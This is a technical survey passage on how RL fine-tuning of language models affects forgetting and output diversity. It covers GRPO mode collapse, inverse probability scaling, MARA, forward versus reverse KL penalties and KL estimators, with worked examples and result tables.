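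Averages hid this collapse because science and reasoning scores rose in the same runs. Kumar and colleagues therefore report the change on the worst-affected benchmark, then the average over the worst two, and so on up to all ten. SFT did even more damage, with a worst loss of 78.8% on the same medical task. In four text-only models, RL caused far less forgetting.

Their remedy, content-free anchoring, uses sequences of random tokens. Before training, the team runs the base model on 1,280 such sequences and records its predictions at each point. During RL, a penalty grows as the policy's predictions on the same sequences move away from those records. The comparison uses the vectors that represent tokens in the model, so swapping a word for a close synonym adds little to the penalty. Across the three subjects and three model sizes, the worst loss on any benchmark was between 0.1% and 9.1%.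 Every other kind of method they tested across the full set lost at least 36% on at least one benchmark.

Random text can protect real abilities because both depend on the same weights. According to Kumar and colleagues, the subject of the sequences matters much less than whether they are sensitive to the weight changes that training makes. They also show that when the new task conflicts with an old ability, protecting that ability requires relevant examples.

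They also tried a version of the digit problem and got a very different result from Shenfeld and colleagues. After GRPO on the digits, the network's accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. Their network had learned only clothing beforehand, while Shenfeld and colleagues' network had learned both tasks. This difference may matter a great deal. A network that already gives sensible answers to the new task can improve by changing how often it gives each one, but a network that starts from nothing has to build the skill, and RL then has no nearby solution to settle on.

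### What survives of the claim

Several groups have found that RL usually preserves earlier abilities better than SFT when the model is trained on text tasks it can already do some of the time. The four-way test and the regenerated answers make on-policy data the most likely reason. RL's advantage over carefully tuned SFT is much smaller than the first comparisons suggested, and on some tasks it disappears. Measuring what remains would require searching low learning rates for SFT and tuning RL equally thoroughly, which neither side has yet done.

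For an engineer with good example answers, tuned SFT is the better first attempt because it takes less computation. If it cannot reach the required gain without a large drop in old abilities, as on the bar exam, SDFT can use the same examples. If a program can check answers and the model sometimes gets them right, SFT on regenerated answers or full RL is worth the extra computation. With any of these methods, the engineer needs to test the old abilities and report each score as well as the average.

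## How reward maximisation concentrates a policy on a few outputs

The on-policy data that helps RL preserve earlier abilities can also reduce the variety of a model's answers to a single prompt. The model's most likely answers appear most often in that data, and training on it can make them even more likely.

### Expected reward does not count variety

Without a KL penalty or any other extra term, RL maximises the expected reward:

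J = Σ p(y) r(y)

The sum runs over all possible answers to a prompt, p(y) is the probability of answer y, and r(y) is its reward. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, J is the probability of a right answer. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that all policies that give only right answers then get the same maximum score, whether they spread their probability over a hundred solutions or repeat one. If all five jokes in the earlier example earn 1, the policy that tells each joke 20% of the time scores 1, and so does the policy that tells one of them 96% of the time.

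J cannot explain collapse on its own, because it is no higher for the collapsed policy than for one that spreads probability over equally rewarded outputs. The pressure towards collapse comes from how training changes the probabilities.

### The feedback loop

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified model that picks one answer from a fixed list. It has an adjustable score z for each answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

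p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k)

Raising one score raises that answer's probability and lowers all the others. The slope of the expected reward with respect to score i is

dJ/dz_i = p_i r_i − p_i Σ p_k r_k = p_i a_i

where a_i is the answer's reward minus the policy's average reward. This is the advantage before GRPO divides it by the standard deviation. If training takes very small steps up this slope, each score changes at the rate p_i a_i. The log-ratio of two answers, log(p_i / p_j), equals z_i − z_j, so it changes at the rate

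p_i a_i − p_j a_j

The factor p_i comes from on-policy sampling. An answer the model gives 30% of the time makes up 30% of the samples, so it gets more reinforcement than an equally good answer the model gives 20% of the time.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, which the model gives with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and it answers wrongly the other half of the time. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.5, and each correct answer has an advantage of 0.5. Although the two correct answers earn the same reward, the log of the ratio of their probabilities grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the more likely one takes up a growing share of the samples.

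### Whether collapse is inevitable

The drift towards collapse slows as the model improves, because a correct answer's advantage shrinks when most answers are correct. Sinha and colleagues nevertheless call collapse inevitable under expected reward. If two correct answers have probabilities of 0.57 and 0.38 and a wrong one has 0.05, the correct answers are still in the ratio 3 to 2, but each has an advantage of only 0.05. Their log-ratio grows at 0.0095, less than a fifth of the earlier rate. At 100% accuracy, it would not grow.

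How far the policy narrows therefore depends on how much drift accumulates before accuracy nears 100%. The equations have an exact solution for this example if we treat all the wrong answers as one. From starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, it gives the following path, where training time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

| Accuracy | Leading answer's share of correct output | Training time |
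|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0 |
| 95% | 73% | 16 |
| 99% | 83% | 66 |
| 99.9% | 93% | 560 |

The leading answer's share approaches 100% only as accuracy does, and each further gain in accuracy takes much longer than the last. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, from a uniform start, the shortfall in reward after t steps is at most a constant divided by t. In this example the error rate also falls roughly as 1/t. A drift towards the leading answer that fades this slowly still adds up without limit, so collapse onto that answer is inevitable in this model if training never ends. A real run may stop while both answers are still in regular use.

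For a single question, GRPO follows the same path but moves faster at high accuracy, because it divides the advantages by a standard deviation that shrinks as the answers become more uniform. However, a group in which every answer is right produces no update. At 95% accuracy, this happens to 66% of groups of eight.

Lochab and colleagues simulated GRPO with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. They ran it five times from each of three starting mixtures, and in every run one correct output came to dominate. This was always the correct output that was most likely at the start, except when the starting probabilities were equal. In that case, chance differences in the samples decided which output dominated, and one did so in three runs while the other two did so in one run each. The narrowing was still incomplete after 300 steps from a mildly uneven start, with the entropy among correct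 outputs at 32% of its maximum.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, with unlimited training and no KL penalty, both REINFORCE and GRPO settle on one of several equally good choices.

Sinha and colleagues go too far when they claim that collapse does not depend on the optimisation algorithm. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares the softmax rule with one from evolutionary game theory, under which each score changes at the rate a_i, without the factor p_i. The log-ratio then changes at the rate a_i − a_j, which is the difference between the two rewards. Two correct answers that earn the same reward therefore stay in the ratio 3 to 2, although this rule also increases expected reward. In their abstract, Sinha and colleagues describe the log-ratio as changing in proportion to the reward difference, which fits this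 rule better than their own theorem.

*Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (Hu, Ji and Telgarsky, 2021) gives a stronger counterexample. It studies a method that, in the simplest setting, follows the rule without p_i and has no entropy bonus or KL penalty. The paper proves that, with high probability, the forward KL from the most varied optimal policy to the trained one stays below a fixed limit throughout training, so the trained policy never drops any of the best actions. The proof covers policies much simpler than a language model, but it shows that maximising expected reward does not by itself force a collapse. Collapse requires an update that also favours common answers, as the usual policy gradient does.

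Sinha and colleagues also write that their equation holds whatever entropy bonus or KL penalty is present, as long as the objective remains expected reward. But adding either one changes the objective. If training also rewards the entropy H of the answers with weight τ, the log-ratio changes at

p_i a_i − p_j a_j − τ [ p_i (log p_i + H) − p_j (log p_j + H) ]

With probabilities of 0.57, 0.38 and 0.05 and τ = 0.1, the new term contributes −0.021 and brings the total to −0.011, so the two correct answers move closer together. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r/τ), so answers with equal rewards get equal probabilities. *Weight Ensembling* proves that a KL penalty also prevents full collapse under REINFORCE by preserving the initial proportions of the good choices.

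A weak term of this kind may not slow the drift enough, and many entropy bonuses act on single tokens rather than whole answers. In the simulation by Lochab and colleagues, an entropy bonus kept the correct outputs balanced but also made wrong ones more likely.

### Unequal and noisy rewards

When rewards differ even slightly, the mix of answers affects expected reward. If one acceptable answer earns 1 and another earns 0.9, the policy with the highest expected reward gives the first answer every time, because any use of the second lowers the average.

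Unequal rewards also sustain the drift when accuracy is high. Suppose the more common correct answer in the example earns 1 and the other earns 0.9. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the log-ratio grows at 0.072, compared with 0.05 under equal rewards. With probabilities of 0.57, 0.38 and 0.05, it grows at 0.055, nearly six times the rate under equal rewards, because the second answer now earns less than the policy's average reward and training lowers its probability.

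Training can even favour a worse answer for a while because it is more probable. If the answer with probability 0.3 earns 0.9 and the one with probability 0.2 earns 1, the log-ratio still moves towards the worse answer, at a rate of 0.023. *On the Global Convergence Rates* gives a three-action example in which the policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The policy first moves towards an inferior action and takes over 7,000 steps to escape. With the first two probabilities swapped, it gets close to the best policy within 100 steps.

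Noise matters most when the answers are all good. Five jokes with the same reward would all have an advantage of zero, so the feedback loop would not start. But a reward model that imitates human preferences rarely gives identical scores. Suppose it scores four jokes at 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the last joke has an advantage of +1.73, the same as the one right answer among four in the earlier chemistry example, even though it scored only 0.01 higher than the other jokes.

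If the reward model makes the same small error every time, training reinforces it as if it were a real preference. Random errors cancel on average, but each update still moves the policy in a random direction. By chance, these movements can add up and shift the policy away from an even mixture of outputs, and maximising expected reward does not correct the shift.

### Correct answers that rarely appear

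The equation for the log-ratio describes average updates, but in practice training uses small groups of samples. A correct answer with a probability of 0.01 has a 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, chance of appearing at least once in a group of eight. Training cannot directly reinforce that answer in the other 92.3% of groups.

A missed answer can lose probability while the model's accuracy rises, as Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) show in *F-GRPO*. This risk arises when a group contains both right and wrong answers, so that GRPO makes an update, but does not contain the rare one. If μ is the probability of any correct answer, τ the probability of the rare one and N the group size, such an update occurs with probability

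(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The risk is greatest for medium-sized groups, because very small groups often have uniform rewards and cause no update, while very large ones usually include the rare answer. The table compares the formula's results for a question with 50% accuracy and a rare answer at 1% with Plyusov and colleagues' results from training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Pass@256 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 256 attempts.

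| Group size | Updates that miss the rare answer | Accuracy on one attempt | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 84% | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 92% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 85% | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 72% | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Pass@256 was lowest where the formula gives the most missed answers. The exact match is partly luck, because other values of μ and τ would move the formula's peak, and the result comes from a single sweep on one model. A fall in pass@256 also doesn't prove that a model has lost alternative solutions to the same problem, since Plyusov and colleagues saw pass@k fall during training on mazes that each had only one accepted route. Their simulation with 10,000 correct actions gave more direct evidence of such a loss. Total accuracy rose at every group size, but most of the correct actions lost probability at intermediate sizes.

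Failing to sample a rare correct answer does not bias the average update, because the answer gets a large push when it does appear. If it is the only correct answer among eight samples, its GRPO advantage is +2.65. But a training run may include each question only a few times. Lochab and colleagues made two passes through their training problems with eight samples per problem each time, so an answer with a probability of 1% had only a 15% chance of appearing at all. They call the loss of such answers irreversible, which is too strong for an answer with a probability of 1% but close to the truth for one at 0.001%.

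Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, call this effect selection bias. They prove that, in RL with a KL penalty, the more likely of two correct answers is at least as likely as the other to gain probability, because the model is more likely to find it. They also describe a reinforcement bias, in which, once the model has found every correct answer, each gains probability in proportion to its original probability. These gains don't change the ratio between two correct answers, so in their analysis the mix of correct answers changes only when the model misses some.

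A language model almost never writes the same long solution twice, so the probabilities in these examples have to refer to families of solutions that use the same method. Reinforcing one method may also make a related one more likely, which the simple models leave out. This effect could speed up or slow down the narrowing.

### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues propose to cancel the factor p_i by dividing each reward by the answer's current probability:

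r(scaled) = r_i / p_i

They call this inverse probability scaling (IPS). Training treats the p_i in the denominator as a fixed number. Otherwise it would cancel the probability in the expected reward, leaving a constant from which the model could learn nothing. With R as the sum of the rewards of all possible answers, each score now changes at r_i − p_i R, and the log-ratio of two answers changes at

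(r_i − r_j) − (p_i − p_j) R

In the example with correct answers at 0.3 and 0.2, R is 2 and the log-ratio changes at a rate of −0.2, so the rarer answer catches up. The probabilities stop changing when p_i = r_i / R for every answer, which here is 50% for each correct answer and zero for wrong ones. Sinha and colleagues prove that the simplified model always converges to this distribution if no reward is negative.

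Probabilities proportional to reward are not always desirable. Two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9 get probabilities of 53% and 47%, which preserves a good alternative. But if one excellent answer has a reward of 1 and a hundred mediocre ones have 0.1 each, the excellent answer gets a probability of only 9%. The method therefore suits tasks where unacceptable answers get zero reward.

To use IPS with GRPO, Sinha and colleagues estimate each answer's probability from its frequency in the group. Suppose a group of eight samples contains correct answer A five times, correct answer B once and wrong answers twice. A's reward becomes 1 ÷ (5/8), or 1.6, and B's becomes 8. The average over the group is 2, so training pushes A down. Ordinary GRPO would have pushed up each sample of A and B by the same amount. Because very small frequencies produce huge rewards, a minimum value for the estimated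 probability limits the scaling.

The estimate cannot help an answer that is missing from the group. If one correct answer has a probability of 1% and another 49%, the common one is sampled 49 times as often in ordinary training. With IPS, groups of eight and no limit on the scaling, each answer receives the same total scaled reward in any group where it appears, but the common one appears in about 13 times as many groups.

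The first test was a grid on which an agent moves until it chooses to stop, and the reward depends on where it stops. In two dimensions, ordinary GRPO settled on one of four equally good regions despite an entropy bonus, while IPS covered all four and reduced the distance from the reward-proportional distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

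Another grid had two equally rewarded endpoints, one with 35 routes to it and the other with seven. After training with GRPO, the policy almost always went to the endpoint with more routes. With IPS, it kept reaching both endpoints regularly but still narrowed to a few routes to each.

Sinha and colleagues then trained the language model Gemma 3 4B on HypoSpace, a set of problems that each have several valid solutions. The model had to propose causal graphs that fit some observations, arrangements of blocks that match a view from above, or logical expressions that fit a partial table of inputs and outputs. The researchers measured the percentage of all valid solutions that the model found in repeated attempts. FlowRL is another method designed to match probabilities to rewards.

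| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with IPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| Block arrangements | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Logical expressions | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

These are large gains, but each task had at most 50 training problems, and the result for causal graphs came from the best of 15 combinations of group size and minimum probability. With groups of four, IPS found only 17.6% of the graphs. The comparison also leaves out the model before training, so it does not show how much variety GRPO removed.

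In the molecule experiments, a small chemical language model searched for possible drugs against a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. A program scored each molecule on its predicted binding, its resemblance to known drugs and whether chemists could make it. Within a limit of 10,000 scored molecules, IPS found 7,371 different ones above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for the established method REINVENT. Above 0.85, IPS found 1,580 and REINVENT found 418. With only certain chemical reactions allowed and a limit of 5,000 scored molecules, IPS found 1,478 above 0.80 and REINVENT found one.

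This comparison both replaced REINVENT's learning algorithm with GRPO and added IPS, so the gain may not come from IPS. If every molecule in a group is different, each has the same estimated probability, so IPS multiplies all the rewards by the same number. GRPO then cancels that number when it divides by the standard deviation.

Mathematical reasoning poses the same difficulty. If an outcome means the final answer, all correct solutions to a problem usually count as one outcome, so IPS does nothing to preserve different methods. If an outcome means the full text, nearly every sample is unique. Sinha and colleagues also note that IPS does not apply directly to RL methods that use a second network to estimate rewards.

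Lochab and colleagues use the probability that the policy itself gives to each complete solution, instead of counting outcomes. Their method, UCPO, keeps the total reinforcement for correct solutions the same but shifts part of it from likely solutions to unlikely ones. On five mathematics tests, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average pass@64 from 68.4% with GRPO to 73.2%, while accuracy on one attempt stayed about the same, at 33.9% compared with 34.1%. For a smaller model with 1.5 billion weights, pass@64 rose from 74.8% to 78.3%, but accuracy on one attempt fell from 41.8% to 39.7%.

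## What a KL penalty preserves and what it does not

A KL penalty lowers a policy's score as the policy moves away from the reference model. With the reward alone, all policies that give only right answers share the highest score. With the penalty, only one policy scores highest, and its formula shows how much variety the penalty can preserve. Training often stops short of that policy, though, so a model can lose variety that the highest-scoring policy would keep.

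### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where the sums run over all possible answers y, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define a new distribution

G(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log G(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z. When we put this in place of r(y) in the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel and leave

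J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ G)

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore G, the reference model's probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to sum to 1.

On the question from the previous section, the base model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and is wrong the other half of the time. If the base model is also the reference model, the best policy at β = 1 gives the correct answers 44% and 29% of the time and is wrong 27% of the time. At β = 0.1, exp(r/β) is about 22,000 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the figures become 60%, 40% and 0.005%.

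Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the effect of a given β depends on how good the base model already is. For the best policy to be right 90% of the time, β must be 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Using the same β for base models with different accuracies therefore means training them towards different targets.

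GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the formula to compare any two answers. Z cancels, which leaves

log( G(y₁) / G(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

If the reference model gives two answers the same probability and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, the better answer is exp(0.1/β) times as likely as the other under the best policy. That ratio is 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, it is more than 10⁴³, so a small difference in reward is enough to remove a good answer.

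If two answers have equal rewards, the last term is zero and β drops out. The two correct answers in the example therefore stay in the ratio 3 to 2 at every β. Similarly, if the reference model uses one correct method once for every 99 uses of another, changing β does not alter that ratio.

When answers differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which one the trained policy favours. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the reference model favoured an answer with a reward of 0.75 over one with a reward of 1. Their formula predicted that the trained policy's preference would switch at β = 0.132, and it did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

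### Whether the objective itself causes collapse

In the 2026 conference version of their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective itself causes a loss of diversity, whichever algorithm optimises it. This is right when rewards are unequal and the penalty is weak, but misleading when rewards are equal, because a model that keeps its original ratio of 99 to 1 has lost no variety. GX-Chen and colleagues count a policy as varied only if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability, so by their standard a model that starts out lopsided and stays that way has collapsed.

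*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that the best policy gives every answer a probability above zero if the reference model does. But that probability can still be far too small to matter, and at a ratio of 10⁴³ nobody would ever see the second answer.

GRPO can magnify small differences in reward because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation but does not rescale the penalty. In the earlier example, the reward model gives one joke 0.81 and the others 0.80. The original GRPO experiments used β = 0.04. At that value, without the division, the first joke becomes only 1.3 times as likely as another joke that was equally likely under the reference model. The division raises the difference between the two scores to at least 2, which makes the first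 joke more than 10²¹ times as likely. Small groups weaken this effect because they are more likely to contain only identical jokes, in which case the reward does not change the model.

### Changing the rewards to balance the good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). In each batch, it picks out the answers whose reward reaches a chosen threshold. The one that the reference model finds most likely becomes the anchor, z, and every other good answer receives the reward

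r(new) = r(z) + β ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. In the running example at β = 0.1, the more common correct answer is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. The other correct answer receives 1 + 0.1 × log(0.3/0.2), or 1.04, which makes the two equally likely under the best policy. Unlike inverse probability scaling, MARA uses the reference model's probabilities, which stay fixed during training, so it doesn't require counting how often each answer appears in a group.

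In the first test, Qwen2.5-3B was asked to produce either 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs across a range of β values ended up producing only one number. Most of them settled on 1, which the base model already preferred. With MARA, many runs learned the format and produced the two numbers about equally often.

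In the second test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests with a reward model, then gave it a separate set of creative questions. A second reward model scored the answers. The table also gives the average number of distinct kinds of answer and a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning. The team added MARA to RLOO, a relative of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

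| Training | Score from the second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors for the number of distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the version with forward KL stands out. Neither version recovered the base model's spread of meanings. In the third test, a search for drug molecules, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than the established method REINVENT. On one of the two tasks, however, MARA's molecules that passed the lower threshold covered fewer distinct structural groups than REINVENT's, 59 compared with 67. Overall, there is strong evidence that MARA works on a tiny problem, but only modest evidence that it works on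 realistic ones.

MARA also removes part of the penalty's benefit. A program that checks final answers may accept a garbled solution, and an ordinary penalty keeps such solutions rare because the reference model would almost never write them. MARA raises the reward for a garbled solution enough to make it as likely as a clear one. The adjustment can be large for long texts, whose probabilities vary widely. If one correct solution's log-probability under the reference model is 50 nats lower than another's, MARA adds 5 to its reward at β = 0.1, five times the reward for a correct answer, but only 0.05 at β = 0.001.

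### Why training can lose proportions that the best policy keeps

The formula for G cannot explain why runs with equal rewards for 1 and 2 ended on a single number. With equal rewards, the best policy keeps the base model's ratio between the probabilities of 1 and 2 at every β. If the base model gave 1 the higher probability, a run that settled on 2 was therefore not converging to the best policy. The explanation must lie in the path training takes.

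Dymetman proves that as β approaches zero, the best policy for right-or-wrong rewards approaches the base model restricted to its right answers. In the running example, this policy gives one correct answer 60% of the time and the other 40%. Of all policies that are always right, it is the closest to the base model, with a reverse KL of log(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training ends at the same policy even without a penalty.

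The proof splits each update into two steps. The first removes the wrong answers from the current policy's distribution and rescales the rest, which gives a target of 60% and 40%. The second moves the policy as close to this target as possible in forward KL. A policy that can represent any distribution reaches the target in one update, and the ratio stays at 3 to 2.

Each update in ordinary policy-gradient training covers only a small part of that distance. In the simplified model from the previous section, each score changes in proportion to the answer's target probability minus its current probability. The differences are 0.3 for the common correct answer, 0.2 for the rarer one and −0.5 for the wrong ones, so the common answer becomes more likely relative to the rarer one. Later steps would correct this if the target stayed fixed. But each update derives a new target from the current policy,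 so the distorted ratio carries over into the new target, which is the feedback loop described earlier.

The theorem allows incomplete steps if the errors they leave add up to a finite total. In this example, each step leaves an error at least as large as the policy's current error rate. That rate falls too slowly for the total to be finite, so plain policy-gradient training does not meet the condition. Shenfeld and colleagues warn that neural networks may not have the geometry their proof requires.

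The theorem may still explain why RL stays fairly close to the base model. When the policy in the example reaches 99.9% accuracy, the leading answer makes up 93% of its correct output. The policy's reverse KL from the base model is then 0.97 nats, compared with the minimum of 0.69. A policy that always gave the rarer correct answer, as it might after SFT on only that answer, would be 1.61 nats away. So a policy can lose most of its variety on a question and still be closer to the base model than some SFT policies would be.

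A KL penalty counteracts the drift, but only once the policy has moved away from the reference model. The two are identical at the start of training, so the penalty has no effect when the drift is fastest. The table shows how fast the reward and a penalty with β = 0.04 each change the log-ratio of the two correct answers, at points along the path that the policy follows without a penalty.

| Accuracy | Leading answer's share of correct output | Push from the reward | Pull from the penalty |
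|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | +0.050 | 0 |
| 95% | 73% | +0.022 | −0.011 |
| 99% | 83% | +0.007 | −0.014 |

The penalty begins to restore the original ratio only once accuracy reaches somewhere between 95% and 99%. Few training runs reach that accuracy on hard questions. At β = 0.04, the best policy for a question that the base model gets right once in a hundred attempts would be wrong about once in 700 million attempts. A model that still makes frequent mistakes on such questions is far from the best policy, so that policy's proportions are a poor guide to the model's own.

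Sinha and colleagues similarly say that the KL penalty merely opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. With inverse probability scaling, they would use the penalty only to keep the policy near its reference model.

The rates in the table are also averages. In practice, training estimates the penalty from answers sampled from the current policy. Once an answer is too rare to appear in those samples, neither the reward nor the penalty can directly raise its probability.

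### When the model cannot represent the best policy

The base model's distribution restricted to right answers is hard to match because a language model writes one token at a time. Suppose the base model starts 60% of its solutions with algebra, which works half the time, and 40% with geometry, which works a quarter of the time. Of its right answers, 75% use algebra. To match that distribution, the policy has to start with algebra 75% of the time, so it must have learned how often each opening leads to a right answer. The same holds at every later token. Dymetman cites proofs that for some models and some simple checking programs, no model that writes token by token can match the distribution.

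Dymetman illustrates the consequences with a toy model small enough for exact calculation. The model generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the base model generates a correct one 35% of the time. The policy being trained chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it cannot use the first token when choosing the last. If it learns to generate both 0-1-0 and 2-1-2, it will also generate 0-1-2 and 2-1-0, which are incorrect.

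Copying the previous token avoids the problem, because 0-0-0, 1-1-1 and 2-2-2 are all correct. At β = 0.2, the trained policy produced these three sequences 97% of the time. At β = 0.1, it produced 0-0-0 alone 97% of the time, and its entropy was 0.22 nats, compared with about 2.0 nats for the base model restricted to correct answers. The six correct sequences other than these three make up about half of that restricted base distribution, but the trained policy almost never produced them.

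Dymetman attributes the collapse to the policy's limited memory combined with a weak penalty. As β falls, accuracy counts for more, and the easiest way for a policy to be accurate is to memorise a few right answers. This explains why the policy narrows to three sequences but not why it then narrows to one. A policy with the same limited memory could write 0-0-0, 1-1-1 and 2-2-2 in the base model's proportions and always be right. From Dymetman's figures, that policy's reverse KL from the base model would be about 1.7 nats, compared with 2.2 for a policy that only wrote 0-0-0. The varied policy therefore scores higher on the penalised objective at every β, but training failed to find it.

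In another of Dymetman's experiments, the policy still collapsed when trained with a weak penalty, even though it could look at all the earlier tokens and so could represent the best policy exactly. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse. This suggests starting with a strong penalty and weakening it gradually, although a toy problem with 27 possible outputs provides little evidence of how a language model would respond.

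### Reversing the direction of the penalty

The usual penalty, the reverse KL, hardly increases when the policy drops some of the reference model's answers. The forward KL grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving any one of those answers approaches zero. Researchers often call the reverse KL mode-seeking and the forward KL mass-covering, and several have proposed the forward KL as a remedy for collapse.

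GX-Chen and colleagues warn that this intuition may fail once a reward enters the objective. With a forward KL penalty, the best policy is

G(y) = β π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Two answers with equal rewards again keep the reference model's ratio, so the forward KL does no more than the reverse KL to promote a rare method. With unequal rewards, it concentrates the policy much more gently. If the reference model gives only two answers, each half the time, and their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, the formulas give the following ratios.

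| β | Ratio with reverse KL | Ratio with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 200 |

A ratio of 200 is still collapse for most purposes, but an answer that appears once in 200 attempts is recoverable. The forward KL also leaves more mistakes than the reverse KL. In the running example at β = 0.1, the best policy is wrong 4.8% of the time under the forward KL and 0.005% under the reverse KL.

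GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with this objective does not minimise the forward KL to any fixed target. In their experiments, the forward KL without MARA did not prevent collapse on the task of producing 1 or 2.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, attribute much of the loss of variety in reasoning models to the reverse KL. They replace it with either the forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion weights on mathematics and on writing database queries. Their method beat GRPO on single attempts and on pass@k, and reduced forgetting on tasks outside the training data.

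These gains need not contradict the warning from GX-Chen and colleagues. Li and colleagues compute their penalty on answers sampled from the initial model. If that model used a method often enough for it to appear in those samples, the method stays in the training data even after the policy stops using it. The penalty thus avoids the sampling problem of the reverse KL, whatever the shape of the best policy. Li and colleagues compare it to rehearsal, and it closely resembles replaying the model's own text, which also limits forgetting under SFT. The penalty saves computation too, because the reference model does not have to run during training.

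Li and colleagues recommend in their published code penalty coefficients of 0.01 to 0.05 for the forward KL and 0.05 to 0.2 for the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Dymetman recommends using the forward KL more directly, by restricting the base model to right answers and minimising the KL from that distribution to the policy. This amounts to SFT on the base model's right answers. It trains the policy to cover all of them, but a policy that cannot represent the target distribution loses accuracy by doing so. In the three-token toy, the policy with the lowest forward KL was right only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. Dymetman also cites a 2026 study, written with Kruszewski and others, that used divergences between the forward and reverse KL and found a tradeoff between accuracy and coverage. Coverage on the training task also does not guarantee retention on other tasks, as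 Chen and colleagues found when their Self-SFT runs showed severe forgetting.

### How training programs estimate the penalty

Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible texts, so training programs estimate it from the sampled answers. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the two usual formulas, K1 and K3. If s is the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's, they are

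K1 = −log s

K3 = s − 1 − log s

Suppose the policy gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, while the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. K1 is 0.69 when the policy samples the first token and −0.41 when it samples the second. K3 is 0.19 for the first token and 0.09 for the second. Both average 0.14, which is the true KL divergence, but K3 varies less and is never negative.

An estimate of the KL divergence can be right on average and still move the weights in the wrong direction. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward and treat it as a fixed number, or it can put the estimate in the loss and differentiate it. K1 gives the correct gradient on average when it is in the reward. In the loss, its average gradient is zero, because the gradients of the sampled tokens' log-probabilities cancel out over the policy's own samples, so the penalty only adds noise. Shah and colleagues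 found these results with on-policy training data.

| Estimator and place | Average push on the weights | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | Wrong | Stable |

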